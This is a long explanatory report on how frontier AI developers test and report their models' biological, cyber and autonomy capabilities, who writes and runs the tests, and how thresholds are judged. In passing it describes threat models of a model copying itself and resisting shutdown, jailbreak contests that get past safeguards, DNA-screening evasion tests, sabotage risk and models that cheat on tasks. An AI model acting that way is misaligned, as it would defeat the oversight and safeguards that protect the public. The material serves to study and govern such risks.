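# Frontier AI developers as the main source of evidence on their own models' dangerous capabilities

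## What is dangerous-capability evidence, and who can produce it?

Dangerous-capability evidence is information about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do things that could enable severe harm. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most of the evidence consists of test results. Companies use it to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments use it to decide whether to step in. Much of the published evidence comes from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other organizations test the same models, with varying amounts of help from the developers.

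### Three hazards

Testing concentrates on biology, cyberattack and autonomy. In biology, the fear is that a model could guide someone with an undergraduate science education through making and releasing a pathogen that kills on a large scale. In cyberattack, a small criminal gang could, for example, shut down a power grid by using a model to find weaknesses in the operator's software and write the code to exploit them. Without the model, the gang would need specialists it could never hire.

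Autonomy is a looser category that covers at least two fears. One is that a model copies itself onto rented servers, earns the money to pay for them, and keeps running after its owner tries to switch it off. The other is that a model still under its company's control does the work of AI research staff so well that new models arrive much faster, bringing the other dangers before anyone has prepared. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research are the most common concerns in those policies, and only some of the policies cover self-copying.

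Some dangerous capabilities are more immediate concerns than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report's experts judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas.

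### From an ability to a risk

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model can do something very harmful from whether it has any tendency to do so. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether it can. Some evaluations are written exams, for instance on how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure. Others give the model a practice computer system and ask it to find a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by breaking in. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with a model's help with how well others do it without.

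All of these depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, software tools, extra computing or further training. Refusals interfere with this, so evaluators who want to measure ability apart from safeguards ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse requests.

A model's good result on a capability test does not measure risk, because much else has to happen before a correct answer leads to casualties. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes information as only one of the "ingredients" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. A weapon-maker also needs laboratory equipment and restricted materials, which export controls and licences often make hard to get. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups that want to cause extreme harm often fail.

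The risk also depends on safeguards. A model may refuse to answer a dangerous question, or a classifier (a second program that screens the conversation) may block the answer. These protections are weaker when the developer lets anyone download the model, because users can remove them and nobody can recall the copies. The risk from autonomy depends heavily on how the model is deployed. A model that can rent computers and run its own code has opportunities to cause harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks, regardless of how the two would score on the same test.

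High scores on written tests don't necessarily mean that a model will help novices in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a time when leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

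This result offers little reassurance, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had little power to detect a real difference. The people with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When all the tasks were pooled, the estimated effect of a model was to multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a mild hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). The models also date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old. The trial does show that a model's excellent exam results are not enough to infer that people using it will succeed in the laboratory.

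Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. This rule lets a developer clear a weak model without having to guess at the intentions of people who might misuse it. But the rule is cautious only if testing has found everything the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute has a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much of a model's ability as a well-motivated actor could. It also says that evaluation results cannot serve as an assessment of risk without detailed risk modelling, which means tracing the particular path from an ability to a harm.

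### How the results came to appear in developers' documents

Developers now report these results in documents that were first proposed to address fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that anyone releasing a model attach a record of one or two pages. Outside researchers had found that commercial face-recognition programs made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the companies' documentation had not warned users. A model card would therefore state what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of rude comments, and it did not discuss weapons. It also made a suggestion that remains useful, that the card name the organisation that built the model, partly so that readers can infer potential conflicts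 of interest.

OpenAI cited model cards as an inspiration for the system card it released with GPT-4 in March 2023. In a system card, which some developers still call a model card or model report, a developer reports the tests run on a model and its own safety decisions. All three hazards now appeared in the card. In biology and the other weapons fields, testers found that GPT-4 could save a would-be weapon-maker hours of research, but they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. It could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that exploit them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

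The paper by Shevlane and colleagues followed in May 2023, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. They wanted developers to base training and release decisions on evaluation results, and to report those results to outsiders. Developers then began publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities require which precautions. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own framework to September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require such documents.

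A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger precautions. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the point at which a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known threats. Thresholds gave test results a new consequence, because developers now had to say whether each new model had crossed them. But thresholds are defined by what people could do with a model, while tests produce scores, so someone has to judge which scores amount to "meaningful help". The AI Security Institute would like to fix those scores in advance for every threshold. Anthropic declines to do so in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, arguing that AI is developing too fast for it to specify now which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed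 a threshold.

That difficulty helped bring about the newest kind of document. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model could commit sabotage. Two weeks later it rewrote its framework to require regular risk reports, in which it argues how large the risks from all its current models are. Under the July version of the framework, a new report is due every three to six months, whereas a system card appears with each model. In each report Anthropic must consider abilities, safeguards and threats together and state whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first risk report in the series runs to more than a hundred pages, compared with the two that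 Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

The reports are longer, but Anthropic's own specialists still draft them, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the gain in transparency but says the reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

### Who produces the evidence

First-party evidence, meaning results that a developer both produces and reports, has an advantage because the developer's staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders get through the ordinary programming interface. Shevlane and colleagues, who also want outside audits, write that there is no substitute for internal evaluation.

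Third-party evidence is produced by anyone other than the developer, and some of these producers are much closer to the company than others. Contractors are the closest. For GPT-4, OpenAI hired cybersecurity experts to look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them, then summarised their findings in its own system card. A nonprofit with early access is less close, to a degree that depends on the terms. ARC received several early versions of GPT-4, but it could not train them further. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones. A more recent variation is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to its internal systems.

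Government institutes bring knowledge that private testers mostly lack, especially secret information about real threats. The AI Security Institute, which has been building up its testing team since November 2023, presents itself as an independent check on companies' claims, though it also thinks the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. For its testing, it wants a helpful-only version of the model, the power to switch safeguards off, the ability to train the model further, technical discussions with the company's evaluators, and enough time before release. The developer can grant or withhold each of these. The institute's automated tests take a few days, but thorough work with human experts can take several weeks.

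An outsider who uses only the public product needs no special help from the developer and can test what customers actually use. But when the model refuses a request, the refusal shows only that the safeguard worked, and the tester can't measure the underlying capability. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was not this kind of test, because the models it used had their safety classifiers turned off.

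A test often has more than one producer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues connected with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes between developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. Paying for the evaluation and publishing the result can also be separate roles. Outside researchers wrote LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, but Anthropic ran it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported the score. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and OpenAI published the result. The GPT-4 result is third-party evidence if classified by who did the testing, but a reader who goes by the publisher will attribute it to OpenAI.

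The memo is mostly about the first of these jobs, writing the test, and Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for it.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, secrecy, access to classified information | Expensive; does not help other evaluators to grow |
| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive; takes coordination |
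| An outside body on a grant | Room to experiment; several groups can repeat the work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control |

They first ask who is capable of developing a given test, and then who among those is suitable. They assign tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon to government, because such tests may draw on classified material and need deep access to the model. An uplift trial using unclassified biology needs neither, so they would fund several outside groups to develop it, and perhaps also require the companies to develop their own tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

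Verification makes the company's role in this tolerable. The memo accepts that it might be fair for AI companies, which stand to gain most from the technology, to bear most of the cost of evaluating it, but it does not conclude that they should do the evaluating. It also does not treat outside evaluators as automatically impartial, because an evaluator that depends on repeat business from the companies has a reason to be lenient. One of its proposed remedies is for a public body to negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf, so that they depend less on contracts with the companies they test.

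They also warn that the three jobs overlap. An evaluator may need to know in detail how a test was developed to interpret its score, and developing a method tuned to one model takes nearly as much access as running it. The developer can also remain responsible for interpreting the results even when others did all the earlier work. Under the Anthropic policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, regardless of who wrote and ran the tests.

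## How much of the public evidence comes from the developers?

Developers report a small fraction of all the scores published for AI models, but they run most of the tests of biological, cyber and autonomous ability that appear in their own system cards. Their share of the evidence therefore depends more on which tests one includes than on whether one counts the tests they wrote, the tests they ran or the results they published.

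### All published scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Thirty organizations had contributed results by June 2026. The main source is Every Eval Ever, a community repository that collects the output of common testing programs, scores copied from public leaderboards and direct contributions. Each record has a label showing whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result.

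In the study, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. That party can be anyone, but it is usually an outsider who puts many models through the same test, so the figure doesn't show that developers dominate. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, 383 of 401 models have results only from third parties, six only from their developers and 12 from both. OpenAI reported 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5 in the collection, or 13%.

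The 98.2% measures how rarely anyone checks anyone else's score. Checks on developers are even rarer: a developer and an outsider had both reported on just 180 pairings, about 0.4% of the total. These figures are approximate because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right 77.4% of the time in a sample. When it misses a match, one benchmark with two reporters appears as two benchmarks with one reporter each.

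The study also has a result that counts against the view that developers are the main source. Developers are the only reporters for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 15.1% on agentic ones, which test models on long tasks with software tools. The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, but each figure appears to be a share of the results within its own category. That reading fits the paper's definition of a developer-only result, which is one where every report of that model's score on that benchmark comes from the developer, and its description of such reporting as "most prevalent" for agentic benchmarks.

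On that reading, the 0.8% is weak evidence of how much safety testing developers do. A developer could publish a safety score for every model it has made, and its share would still be tiny if outsiders had run the same benchmark on hundreds of other companies' models.

The safety category also matches the three hazards poorly. Reuel and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sort the benchmarks into 18 categories using only their names, then checked the results by hand. They reserved the safety label for tests of harm avoidance, toxic language and resistance to attack, and added four hacking tests during the review. They had no category for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

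The reviewers classified CloningScenarios, a set of questions about cloning DNA, under "robustness", and noted that they were unsure whether it tested robust behaviour or safety policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists it among the tests Google DeepMind used to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with biological and other weapons. The 0.8% figure therefore leaves out at least one test of dangerous capabilities.

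The repository's models also only loosely represent those of frontier developers. Reuel and colleagues say that the collection leans towards frontier-scale models, but it contains 5,816 models, many times the number that frontier developers have released. Most of the rest must be models that anyone can download and score without permission. The repository is also incomplete. It includes a score from a developer's private test only if somebody copies it from the system card, and outsiders can't add a second score for a test whose questions are secret.

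### What the overlap shows

For the 180 pairings with reports from both sides, the researchers checked whether each side had recorded the settings that another tester would need to repeat the run. Most benchmarks require two settings, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's answers) and the maximum length of an answer. Agentic tests also need a record of the surrounding software, the plan for the test and the limits on the model's effort. On average, outsiders reported 16.6% of the required settings and developers reported 0.0%.

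A blank field shows that the repository lacks the setting, but a developer may have given it in a system card's prose. Still, the outsiders' records passed through the same repository and were more complete. Across the whole collection, 96.5% of results lack at least one of the settings, and no agentic result has a recorded plan or limits. Descriptions of the benchmarks themselves are similarly incomplete. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the information in a 28-item list that includes its purpose and known limitations.

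When several organizations report on the same model and benchmark, their scores often disagree. The researchers found gaps larger than 5% of the scoring range in 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where they could compare scores on the same metric. They also give a much lower figure of 7.2%, but that is a share of all the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with several reporters, most of which apparently have no common metric.

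These disagreements are not evidence that developers inflate their results. In the study's profile of GPT-5, for example, two outside organizations reported different scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. LLM Stats reported 84.7% and Artificial Analysis 98.9%, probably because their set-ups differed. A reader who has only the developer's score therefore can't know how much it would change if a competent outsider repeated the test with slightly different settings.

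### Who wrote and ran the tests in system cards

For the three hazards, the developers' own documents are a better basis for a count. The Future of Life Institute compared, hazard by hazard, what eight companies had disclosed about their testing of models current in late 2025. Its entries for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro are detailed enough to tally who wrote each test. All three companies have since released much stronger models, but the 2025 entries show how the work was divided.

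This count includes each named test once per model, however many parts it has. A test counts as an outside organization's if that organization wrote it, as joint if the developer helped write it or adapted it, and as the developer's if the comparison credits nobody else. The count excludes tests of scheming, a survey of Anthropic's staff, and some anecdotal remarks about hacking, which leaves 37 tests. An asterisk marks the two that outsiders also ran.

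| Model and hazard | Outside author | Shared or adapted | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, biology | Virology Capabilities Test; evasion of DNA-order screening; LAB-Bench; creative biology; computational biology | Long-form virology tasks | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, cyber | CyberGym; Cybench | Irregular's challenges; Incalmo network ranges | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, autonomy | SWE-bench Verified | None | Two internal AI research suites |
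| GPT-5, biology | Virology troubleshooting; Gryphon's tacit-knowledge test; SecureBio's assessment* | ProtocolQA | Long-form biorisk questions; TroubleshootingBench |
| GPT-5, cyber | Pattern Labs' assessment* | None | Capture-the-flag puzzles; cyber range |
| GPT-5, autonomy | None | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Lancer; OpenAI PRs; MLE-Bench; PaperBench; OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | SecureBio's virology questions; LAB-Bench; WMDP | None | Open-ended expert questions |
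| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | InterCode-CTF; Hack The Box | None | In-house puzzles; key-skills benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, autonomy | RE-Bench | None | None |
| **Total** | **18** | **5** | **14** |

Outsiders wrote 18 of the 37 tests, and the developers wrote 14 on their own. But the developers ran 35 of the 37. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Pattern Labs, a security firm, each ran one of the other two, both on GPT-5. All 37 appear in the developers' system cards or technical reports, though at least one outside partner, the security firm Irregular, also published its own account of Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking ability.

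Some of the classifications are debatable. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, began as an academic benchmark, and OpenAI then worked with its creators to filter out faulty problems. It therefore counts as an outsider's test when Anthropic uses it and as an adapted test when OpenAI does. Crediting all five shared or adapted tests to the developers would raise their share of authorship from 38% to 51%. SecureBio's assessment, which covered four areas of biology, could also be counted as either one test or four. If its areas and the three in Pattern Labs' assessment were counted separately, outsiders would have run seven of 42 tests, or 17%. Developers ran most of the tests under either choice, but it is unclear who wrote most of them.

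Credit for a test can change after publication. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it added an acknowledgement that the Center for AI Safety had contributed to the virology test. The Future of Life Institute credits both the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio in its entry for GPT-5, but names only SecureBio in its entry for Claude.

The share of tests written by outsiders varies more by hazard than by company. Outsiders wrote 11 of the 16 biology tests but only two of the ten autonomy tests, while developers wrote seven of those ten by themselves. This is probably because an AI company needs virologists to write a good virology exam, but a test of whether a model can do AI research resembles the work of its own staff. OpenAI built one of its tests from code changes made by its employees. The evidence on automated AI research therefore depends the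 most on developers and would be the hardest for outsiders to replace.

Who wrote a test is a weak guide to how independent the evidence is. For Grok 4, xAI ran four existing benchmarks, one of them in three parts, and the comparison lists no test of automated AI research. Because outsiders wrote every test listed for Grok 4, counting authors would make xAI look less reliant on itself than Anthropic or OpenAI.

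Some developers publish hardly any evidence about their own models' dangerous capabilities. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons, but did not describe the tests' methods or scope. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for any of the three hazards from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, so public evidence about those companies' models in these areas has to come from outsiders. Developers are the main source of evidence only for models from the few companies that publish long system cards, though these companies also build the strongest models.

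### The newest models

The system cards for the late-2026 models contain a similar mixture. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identifies three biology tests that were new to him. OpenAI built two of them. Bio-Probe tests how well the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and EUREKA-Bench tests how well it invents methods for computational biology. Sequitur Research, an outside group, built the third, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. Bio-Probe also depends on outsiders, because seven academics supplied the 21 unpublished experimental results it uses.

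Older tests are still used alongside new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in the life sciences, lists eight biology tests. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench were already in the GPT-5 system card. Others are newer and require predictions about particular laboratory systems, such as whether coronavirus variants can enter cells.

Outside testers can also publish their results themselves, as SecureBio did in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report to OpenAI on November 13, four days before the release. It published its own account on December 2, reporting that it had found no distinct step up in biological capability over earlier models. The test counts entirely as third-party evidence in a tally of pre-release tests, but anyone deciding in the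 first two weeks after release whether to trust the model had to rely on what OpenAI chose to include in its card.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names on November 9. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore test only the version built to withhold dangerous capabilities, so counting Fable's scores as evidence about Mythos would overstate what outsiders know.

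The card for the pair does contain outside work. Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a report by METR on the model's capabilities and a section on testing by the AI Security Institute. The institute's section is in the chapter on alignment, which concerns how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, has a similar layout. Its chapters on alignment and on monitorability (how well overseers can follow what a model is doing) run to about 50 pages, of which about four cover tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

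Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the clearest case of evidence produced without a developer's involvement. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, writes the benchmarks, runs them and publishes the results. In early December 2026, the tracker held 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports covering nine risk areas, four of which Gray Swan classes as catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company also runs public contests to find new attacks. In the one that ended on November 27, about 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded on 2.8% of attempts.

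The tracker covers the newest models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. On the biological misuse benchmark, a single attack got past the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't measure how much the model's answers would help someone make a weapon. A weak model that answered every request would score badly but pose little danger. Another prominent benchmark records how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which is also a measure of behaviour rather than ability. Including Gray Swan's results considerably raises outsiders' share of published safety evidence, but adds much less to public knowledge of the models' underlying capabilities.

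### The tests that decide whether a model crosses a threshold

Not every test in a system card affects the safety decision. For each of the three hazards, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess a capability threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". Turner's extracts describe all three of his biology tests as exploratory, which suggests that they are informational. If so, Sequitur's test counts toward the outsiders' total but did not help decide the model's rating.

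OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its own models. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI would be unlikely to volunteer a Critical rating if it wanted only to reassure the public.

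The 2025 tally also changes if it includes only tests tied to a threshold. Anthropic's framework then had no formal threshold for cyberattack, so this count excludes all four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber tests, including the two Anthropic built with Irregular and with Carnegie Mellon University. In biology, outsiders wrote five of the six tests tied to a threshold and helped with the sixth. For automated AI research, SWE-bench Verified served only as an early checkpoint, and the tests tied to the threshold itself were Anthropic's own.

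Even when outsiders write the tests, the developer decides what score is too high. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

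He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automated research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate came from an outsider and was directly relevant, but Anthropic still had the authority to decide whether a factor of 1.9 was enough to cross the threshold.

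## How do developers test for biological, cyber and autonomy hazards?

Developers describe how a model could lead to catastrophe, set a threshold for that risk and run tests relevant to it. A team inside the company then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The strongest models now score very high on many of the tests, so the conclusions in the newest system cards depend more on expert opinion, comparisons with the previous model and estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

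### From a threat model to a published verdict

Developers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what the AI would contribute. Anthropic uses two for biological and chemical weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and release a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a well-funded team develops a new weapon by using a model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Even this first step depends on the staff's judgement, because they won't test for a path to catastrophe that they haven't thought of.

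The threshold uses the threat model to define a level of capability that a model can reach. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic training, and CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expert. Neither definition specifies a score, and the developer can change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Verdicts from before and after such a change may not be comparable.

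Staff then choose the tests. Anthropic draws on automated tests, uplift trials, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and assessments by outside bodies. It may skip the most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because it expects they wouldn't change the result. This saves effort on weaker models, but staff must judge a model unremarkable without the test most likely to reveal that they are wrong.

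Part of elicitation is choosing which version of the model to test, since developers save many snapshots during training. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering the ordinary snapshot's scores. The helpful-only snapshot still occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic's staff judged that this did not significantly affect their conclusions.

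A more aggressive method is to train the model for the test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, did this with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. They trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. Both still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. A low score after such training is much stronger evidence than a low score from an unmodified model, if the researchers trained the model at least as well as a future attacker could.

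A score means little without a comparison, usually with a human baseline, which is the result people get on the same task. The developer has to decide which people to test. Experts are the natural baseline for a threshold about replacing experts, but for a threshold about helping novices, an uplift trial is more relevant, though much more expensive.

An internal team then weighs all the results together. It has no formula for combining a high exam score with a specialist's poor opinion of the model. The team can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, describes evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. Executives sign off on the assessment, and the company decides how much of it to publish. It may later amend what it published. OpenAI (2026) amended its GPT-6 Astra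 card on September 22, to add results from updated versions of some alignment tests, and again on September 29.

### What each kind of biology test can show

Knowledge questions are the simplest biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions, many with images. A model that does badly on such a test even when properly elicited is unlikely to be much use as an adviser. A high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, much of which may already be in textbooks.

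In troubleshooting tests, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and must identify the cause. These tests come closer to measuring the help a novice would need, because written instructions tend to leave out the practical know-how that experienced scientists pick up at the bench. But the test writers have already noticed the fault and described it clearly, which a novice may be unable to do. In long-form tasks, the model must plan a complex process from beginning to end. These tasks can show that a model answers single questions well but loses track of a long project.

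In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a harmful scenario and then rate how much it helped. They can find mistakes that an exam would miss, such as a confident plan that ignores a practical obstacle. The results are still the opinions of a few people. Of the three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero for usefulness.

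Of these methods, only uplift trials directly measure whether people do better with the model. They are slow, and participants must work on safe substitutes for the real task. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't wait eight weeks each time for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. Smaller, paper-based trials are quicker, but they measure the quality of a plan without testing the laboratory work.

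### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the CB-2 decision: Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The decision on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the assessment of Mythos 5.1.

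| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 counts as notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Evasion of DNA-order screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, for the lower level of concern |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they got | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help on a par with a world-leading expert |

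The first two rows are the main support for the CB-1 decision. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark on both long-form tasks and scored more than two and a half times the experts' average on the virology exam. It fell well short on the screening test, which measures whether a model can design DNA orders that get past gene-synthesis companies' safety checks. But Anthropic has little confidence in that test because its automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might, and the company plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded from the three automated tests that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold.

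The CB-2 decision relied more on people's experience working with the model. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

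These errors matter under Anthropic's definition of CB-2 because a team that has replaced its specialist with a model has nobody to catch the mistakes that only a specialist would notice. In the exercises, Anthropic saw that users who knew how to challenge the model found its errors, while the others carried them into their plans. Anthropic used staff with science training as red-teamers for the first time, and graders considered their plans only marginally feasible.

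One exercise in the same assessment partly supports the opposite conclusion. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired five PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

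Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, and says the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without it, so the exercise couldn't measure how much difference the model made. Only five teams took part, and they worked on a defensive problem, which is too little evidence to overturn the CB-2 verdict. Still, the result suggests that a model with all the listed weaknesses can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge.

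Comparing each model with its predecessor is an efficient way to assess frequent releases, but a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking for particular weaknesses as well as overall change. Results can still change quickly between releases. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that Mythos 5.2 replaced almost 80% more working time than Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

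Anthropic also reduced the potential harm from a wrong assessment by giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. These safeguards restrict some advanced biology research that has both harmful and beneficial uses. A model just below CB-2 therefore gets more protection than the CB-1 label alone would suggest.

### Cyber: from puzzles to real software

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag problems, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It passes if it returns the text, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on such problems rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. These problems test individual skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine many skills and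 doesn't know in advance whether a weakness exists.

Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test whether a model can sustain an attack. The model typically has to break into one computer and work its way through others to a target. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two ranges. The easier one imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy, which is much harder, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so the model must find a route the designers didn't intend. Ranges only imitate real networks, where security staff might notice the intrusion and respond.

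In exploit-development tests, a model must write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, often software that people use. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

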